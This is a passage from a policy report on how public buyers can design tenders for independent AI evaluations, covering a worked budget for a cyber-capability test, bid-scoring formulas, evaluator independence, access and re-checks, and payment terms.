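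The tender can also specify when a new test is due. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. A contract could require harder tasks once the upper end of the interval exceeds, say, three times the estimate. That may happen quickly. METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), less than ten months after Time Horizon 1.1. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

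### A worked specification for the network question

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator has €1.5 million, three contractors and three new models, A, B and C. Each contractor tests one new model, and all three contractors also test a reference model, an open model whose weights the regulator has stored. The regulator already owns the core tasks from an earlier contract, so the budget covers only running them.

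| Part | Share | Amount | Who does what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common core on the new models | 25% | €375,000 | Each contractor tests its own model |
| Common core on the reference model | 10% | €150,000 | All three contractors test the same model |
| Free part | 50% | €750,000 | Each contractor spends €250,000 on its own methods |
| Reserve | 15% | €225,000 | The regulator pays for repeats, bridging tests and follow-up |

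The decision is whether to require stronger safeguards, and the claim is the one about a person with no security training and one attempt in ten. The scenario is a criminal working alone for a week against a company network that nobody is watching. The core then consists of:

- 60 short hacking tasks with five runs each, and a simulated network with up to 30 attempts
- 15 separate practice tasks, which contractors receive first
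- the baseline harness, with five plain instructions written by people who know nothing about security
- a cap of 100 million tokens per attempt on the network, with results also at 10 and 30 million
- safeguards on in the main test, and off in a second one if the provider can arrange it
- the regulator's own scoring software, which counts complete attacks and also records the steps completed

The test needs several wordings of the instructions because the Princeton researchers found that rewording a request can make an agent fail. Thirty attempts are enough for a result of no successes to be reassuring. A contractor could stop early if four of the first ten attempts succeeded, since that would be very unlikely if the true success rate were 10 percent or less.

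The regulator looks at the reference model's results before anyone sees those for A, B and C. With the variances in the earlier example, each contractor's score on the 60 tasks has a standard error of 1.7 points, and chance alone would put the highest and lowest of three scores more than 5.5 points apart only about once in 20 times. If the gap is more than 6 points, the contractors compare code and logs until they find the cause, then repeat the affected runs. If it's smaller, the regulator uses the scores for A, B and C without subtracting the reference scores, because every contractor runs the same software and subtracting would probably add more noise than it removed.

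An agent that follows plain instructions is only a stand-in for a novice. The regulator should therefore set aside one of the three free parts for a small study with real novices, even though this gives that contractor a little less choice. The other two contractors might build a network with active defenders or hire experts to attack the safeguards. Results from the free parts can't rank the three models, but they can show that the core missed something. If model B completes an attack with a contractor's harness that it never finished with the baseline harness, the regulator can use the reserve to test A and C with the contractor's harness.

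This arrangement is expensive. Thirty attempts at up to 100 million tokens each can use up to 3 billion tokens per model, not counting any runs with the safeguards off, and the regulator spends €150,000 on a model it doesn't need to know about. If it only wants to compare A, B and C, it should hire one contractor to test all three. Hiring three makes sense if it also wants independent methods, or if no single firm can run both simulated networks and human studies.

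Leakage is harder to prevent. Three contractors will know the core tasks, and so may any developer that hosts its own model. Some public bodies already keep their tests private. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions, developed with CAISI under its new name, which the partners are withholding so that models won't have seen them. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a programme in which developers submit models to a closed testing environment. A regulator could ask for a closed environment too, or at least for a binding promise not to store the prompts. It could also replace 12 of the 60 tasks each year. If a model did much better on the old tasks than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old ones would probably have leaked. Since outsiders can't check secret tasks for mistakes, the regulator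 has to pay someone to do it.

A common core may also discourage new ideas, since contractors will hire people who can run it. Half the budget pays for work the regulator hasn't specified, which should help, but a contractor will put more effort into a new method if it could be used in more than one report. The regulator could buy the rights to such methods in the contract and promise to consider the best ones for the next version of the core, after a bridging test.

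## How to choose, check and pay evaluators

When half of a tender's budget pays for methods that contractors choose, as in the specification for the network question, bidders will propose very different methods, which might include a study with real novices or a team of hired hackers. The buyer has to rank these bids without having decided which method is better, and later check whether the winner did the work well.

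### Ranking bids with different methods

A panel can judge each bid by asking which result would contradict the claim being tested and whether the proposed work could produce that result. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) suggests that evaluators bid by submitting a full plan, with the question, the system version, the methods, the access they need and the evidence that would support a conclusion. The winning plan then determines the price and payment conditions, and the contractor has to document and justify any later change. The paper is about licensed bodies that would check AI systems against set requirements, but the procedure would also work for a tender.

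To combine quality with price, many public buyers use a formula like this:

total score = (1 − *w*) × quality + *w* × 100 × (lowest price / bidder's price)

Quality is a mark out of 100, and *w* is the weight on price. In an invented example, bidder A asks for €400,000 to build its own harness, make 30 attempts at the simulated network and run a small study with novices. Bidder B asks for €250,000 to make ten attempts with a public harness. The panel gives A 85 for quality and B 65.

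| Weight on price | Bidder A | Bidder B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80.5 | 72.0 | A |
| 30% | 78.3 | 75.5 | A |
| 40% | 76.0 | 79.0 | B |

Bid B, despite its thin method, wins if price counts for more than about 35 percent of the score. Cautious marking also favours B. If the panel had given the bids 80 and 70 for quality, B would have won at any price weight above 21 percent. A buyer that wants quality to matter therefore has to get its panel to use the whole scale.

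Because the formula scores each price against the lowest one, a losing bid can also change which of the other bids wins. Suppose price counts for 40 percent and bidder C offers a nearly worthless test for €100,000, with a quality mark of 30. The totals are then 61 for A, 55 for B and 58 for C. A now beats B, although neither bid has changed. The buyer can prevent this by comparing prices with a published budget, or by fixing the price and letting bidders compete on the work they offer for it.

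Kalkar and colleagues would first check each bid for technical adequacy, security, expertise and staffing, and compare costs only among those that pass. B would fail this check, because ten attempts can't show that a success rate is below one in ten. But if price alone decided among the bids that pass, bidders would aim just above the minimum. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore also count the quality of a firm's earlier work and allow rotation among qualified firms. Rotation spreads the work but gives firms little reason to exceed the minimum. A buyer could instead reject plans that can't support the claim, make the common core compulsory, and then apply the formula with a price weight of about 20 percent, as DSIT did for its £5 million contract.

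### A small trial before the award

A written plan reveals little about how well a team elicits a model's abilities. The buyer could ask shortlisted bidders to test the same version of one model on the same 20 tasks, run each task five times, and hand in their logs after two weeks. The tasks should not come from the core, because losing bidders would then know some of the test questions.

The EPA could check laboratories before awarding contracts because it knew what was in the samples. A buyer of AI evaluations can run a similar check by planting faults, such as a misnamed file or a solution left in the test environment. A bidder that reports these faults has probably read its transcripts.

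The trial scores are a poor way to rank bidders. With the run variance from the earlier example, each bidder's average would have a standard error of 2.9 points, so two equally good teams could differ by 8 points by chance. Ranking by score would also favour a bidder that counted exploits as successes. Asking bidders to explain why their scores differ is more useful, and the trial also gives the buyer an early estimate of how far its contractors' results will diverge.

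Trials are expensive for small organisations. Suppose each trial takes €20,000 of staff time. DSIT's contract attracted 18 bids, so requiring a trial from every bidder would have cost them €360,000 in total, nearly all of it spent by bidders who lost. A small nonprofit that won one tender in five would spend €100,000 on trials for each contract it won. The buyer can instead shortlist four bidders on their written plans and pay each €20,000 for the trial. That adds €80,000, or about 5 percent, to the €1.5 million budget in the network example.

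The buyer should also pay for the tokens. Adan and colleagues distinguish resources that an evaluator controls from credits that a provider can withdraw. A bidder that can afford the trial only with an AI developer's free credits has a reason to keep that developer happy.

### Scoring the evaluators themselves

The EU's AI Office has proposed scoring evaluators as well as their individual pieces of work. It presented the proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the system would cover evaluators' qualification (expertise in the area of risk and the skills to assess it) and their independence from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

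Experts from 19 organisations took part in the workshop. They gave positive feedback, raised questions and concerns, and suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office responded in the workshop and in its report, and says its views may change as the field develops.

Financial independence is hard to score. One evaluator might earn 30 percent of its income from a provider, while another earns nothing from it but employs a lead researcher who hopes to work there. If a regulator added the scores for qualification and independence together, expertise could also make up for dependence. A firm with 95 for qualification and 35 for independence would have the same total as a firm with 65 for each. A separate minimum for each score would prevent this.

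The proposal concerns evaluators that providers hire under the code of practice. In its call for participants, the European Commission excluded experts it may appoint itself, who follow separate rules. An evaluator may therefore have to prove its independence twice, which would burden a team of ten more than a consultancy.

Scores based on a public record would also favour firms with well-known reports over firms whose best work is confidential. The European Commission has asked for ideas about this ahead of a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, who have employee-like access to a developer's internal systems. It has also asked whether public qualification tiers would be useful and who should award them. It suggests the AI Office as one option, but the Office would then be grading some of the firms it hires.

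### Good conditions, good staff and good methods

AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for the conditions of a single evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the forum as an industry group. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, the evaluator needs enough time, enough computing power to explore and repeat tests, and at least open-ended access to query the model, ideally with access to its internals. The evaluator must also control the scope, methods and presentation of results, and be open about how it worked. The forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), lists early uses by METR, Transluce and SecureBio.

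A buyer could copy the AEF-1 conditions into a contract, which would remove some differences in results that have nothing to do with the models. But two evaluators can both meet AEF-1 and still produce results that can't be compared, because they test different things.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticizes the standard's conflict-of-interest rules because the employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation. It omits people who have recently left a developer or are negotiating for a job there. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer to the employment question was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks about a job with the company. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

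Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars control by the developer under test but not by its competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as an embedded assessor in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, the standard would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. No public evidence shows that Anthropic controls Goodfire, but a regulator comparing Anthropic's and OpenAI's models would want to know about the investment before assigning the contract.

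In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a cooling-off period for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, note that former employees may also hold shares they cannot yet sell. But many of the people who understand these models learned about them at AI companies, so a four-year rule for whole organisations could leave a buyer with hardly any bidders. Recusing the person and disclosing the tie would exclude fewer bidders, though in a team of five the remaining members will know that they are testing a colleague's former employer.

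Kalkar and colleagues point out that an evaluator can correctly apply a method that can't support the conclusion, a problem AEF-1's conditions don't capture. For example, a contractor might run the BBQ bias test perfectly but mostly measure how well the model reasons. They propose testing evaluators' skill with practical exercises, some hidden in routine work, and having separate institutions study what each method can measure and under which conditions. Evaluators would have to say when no reliable method exists.

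A tender panel can use the same distinction by giving one mark for the team and another for the evidence behind its method. A team's fame then doesn't affect its mark for evidence, so even a famous team can't earn full marks with an untested idea. Approval should also apply only to a specific type of work. Kalkar and colleagues give the example of an organisation approved to evaluate AI tutors, which should not automatically qualify to assess cyber capabilities.

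Most of the bodies that would certify evaluators and validate methods don't exist yet or have no mandate to do so, as the paper acknowledges. Chowdhury, one of its authors, also runs an evaluation company, so some of the paper's advice concerns that company's market. Until such bodies exist, buyers have to judge for themselves whether an evaluation is valid, so they need at least a few people who could have run it.

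### Access and overlapping work

For the core, contractors need equal access and the same number of working days, counted only from when the access works. The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to have access equivalent to highly privileged employees'. Kalkar and colleagues would instead match access to the question in the approved plan and have an arbitrator settle disputes. If a provider withholds something essential, the evaluator could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the provider would gain less by refusing.

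Contractors should be able to use extra information even when only some of them have it. If one provider opens its internal logs and another doesn't, both contractors can run the core tests through the ordinary interface, and the one with the logs can also use them in the work left to its discretion. Secure offices and staff vetting may cost more than a small firm can afford, so the regulator could provide a secure facility for all contractors.

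Formal access to staff may also be less useful than it seems. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had violated its policies on sensitive information, and it disputed one former employee's account that staff were afraid to speak to third parties.

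Overlapping assignments improve comparisons more than any other term here, and they also cost the most. In the network example, each contractor tested one new model and a shared reference model. With the same number of tests, the buyer could arrange the contractors in a ring: the first tests models A and B, the second tests B and C, and the third tests C and A. The buyer can then compare A with B directly through the first contractor, and indirectly through the other two, who both tested C. With the variances from the theory section, the direct comparison has a variance of 50 and the indirect one 100. Combining them in proportion to their precision gives

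1 / (1/50 + 1/100) = 33

| Design with three contractors and three new models | Tests | 95 percent margin between two models |
|---|---|---|
| Each contractor tests one model | 3 | ±26 points |
| Each also tests a reference model | 6 | ±20 points |
| Each tests two new models in a ring | 6 | ±11 points |
| Every contractor tests all three | 9 | ±8 points |

The ring also gives the buyer a second opinion on every new model. But each provider has to give two evaluators access, and each model needs two firms without conflicts of interest. The ring has no stored model for next year's contractors to retest, and its advantage shrinks if contractors use identical software. It is most useful for free work in which contractors measure the same construct with different tools.

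There may not be enough evaluators for much of this. CNBC reports that the largest developers are turning to a handful of small organisations, mostly nonprofits. Demand will grow in 2028, when Illinois begins to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. A regulator with two suitable bidders might do better to have both test the most important model than to spread them over several models.

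### Code, private tests and publication

A buyer needs the contractor's code as well as its logs to repeat a test. But this code is many evaluators' main commercial asset, and they may raise their price or not bid if they have to give it away. A cheaper option is a limited licence, under which the contractor keeps ownership and the buyer may run the code, or pass it to a successor, only for re-checks and bridging tests.

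Private tasks need stricter terms. If the contractor owns them, it can sell them to other governments, which lowers the price and gives the regulator results from elsewhere to compare with its own. But the contractor could also sell them to a developer, who might train on them. The regulator could buy the core tasks outright and let contractors keep the tasks from their free work, on condition that no developer of a tested model receives them during the contract.

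Publication rights affect comparability because a reader who sees only one of two conflicting results can't tell that they conflict. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum says evaluators should be free to explain how their conclusions differ. It would allow only time-limited redactions, to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety. Kalkar and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company and the oversight body, and giving everyone else a structured statement of the evaluation's scope, overall result and limitations.

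A regulator may have to delay publication during an investigation for longer than evaluators would like, but it can still agree in advance on a publication deadline and the permitted grounds for redaction. A contractor has more reason to record its methods carefully if it expects its disagreement with another evaluator's result to become public.

### Blind re-checks and payment

A re-check works best when the contractor doesn't know which tasks the buyer will pick and the re-checker doesn't know the original result. Suppose a contractor has scored 12 of the 60 core tasks wrongly. A random check of 6 tasks would have a 75 percent chance of including at least one of them, and a check of 12 tasks would have a 95 percent chance. The buyer's staff can rescore tasks from the logs at little cost.

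Rescoring won't reveal weak elicitation. To check for that, the buyer could give a second evaluator two weeks to get the best result it can from the same model. Because the field is so small, the second evaluator will often be a rival that benefits from finding fault. The buyer should therefore decide between the two evaluators by reading both sets of logs rather than by reputation.

Kalkar and colleagues propose setting aside money for repeat work that neither the funders nor the original evaluator could block. They also propose reviewing a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, high-stakes ones and those that have drawn credible complaints. If a review found unsupported conclusions, the evaluator would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. This would give evaluators a strong reason to be careful, but one bad review could bankrupt a small nonprofit, so the contract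 should cap the evaluator's cost.

Paying evaluators directly lets a public buyer remove the dependence on the tested company that distorted the Gujarat pollution audits, but the evaluators may still hope for work from developers. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker behind two new laws on evaluators, who is concerned that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they test. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to those companies. They would also make developers pay into a fund, with a separate administrator choosing and paying the evaluators. A single tender can include the ban, but the fund needs legislation.

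Payments should be tied to milestones, such as the end of data collection, the delivery of logs that others can inspect, and the final report. Kalkar and colleagues rule out bonuses for a favourable result or for finding more failures. An evaluator paid for each dangerous capability it reported would have a reason to count doubtful cases.

A buyer can pay evaluators for accuracy without rewarding favourable or alarming findings. Gujarat's auditors earned more for accurate readings, and an AI buyer can likewise reward correct scoring, because someone can check the scores against the transcripts. It should not pay contractors a bonus for reaching the same overall result, because the easiest way to earn it would be to copy each other.

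The buyer can hold back some of the fee, for example 30 percent (€150,000 on a €500,000 contract), until someone has reproduced the main result. A small nonprofit may not be able to wait three months for that much money, so the buyer should pay for tokens in advance and set itself a deadline for the check.

### When one contractor's method becomes the standard

The first contractor to win a tender often writes the test procedure, as the AI Office's contractors will, and its results become the baseline for later results. When the contract is tendered again, a panel that gives marks for experience with the test will favour the same firm, even if nobody has decided that its method is the best one.

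Standards of conduct can raise a similar problem. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum and heads governance at Transluce, is the lead author of AEF-1 and a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Staff from FAR.AI, SaferAI and SecureBio, the three partners in the EU's CBRN consortium, signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. These people are well placed to say what evaluators need, but the rules may require methods and contacts that other evaluators don't have.

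A buyer with rights to reuse the code and tasks can change contractors, but the new contractor also has to learn the test. The buyer could give the re-checks to a firm that didn't build the test, so that at least one other team can run it when the contract ends. Kalkar and colleagues would spend part of their proposed fund on shared methods and new entrants. In a single tender, the buyer could reserve €50,000 to pay a newcomer to run the core alongside the main contractor and propose one replacement for it. A bridging test would then show what the regulator would gain or lose by switching.
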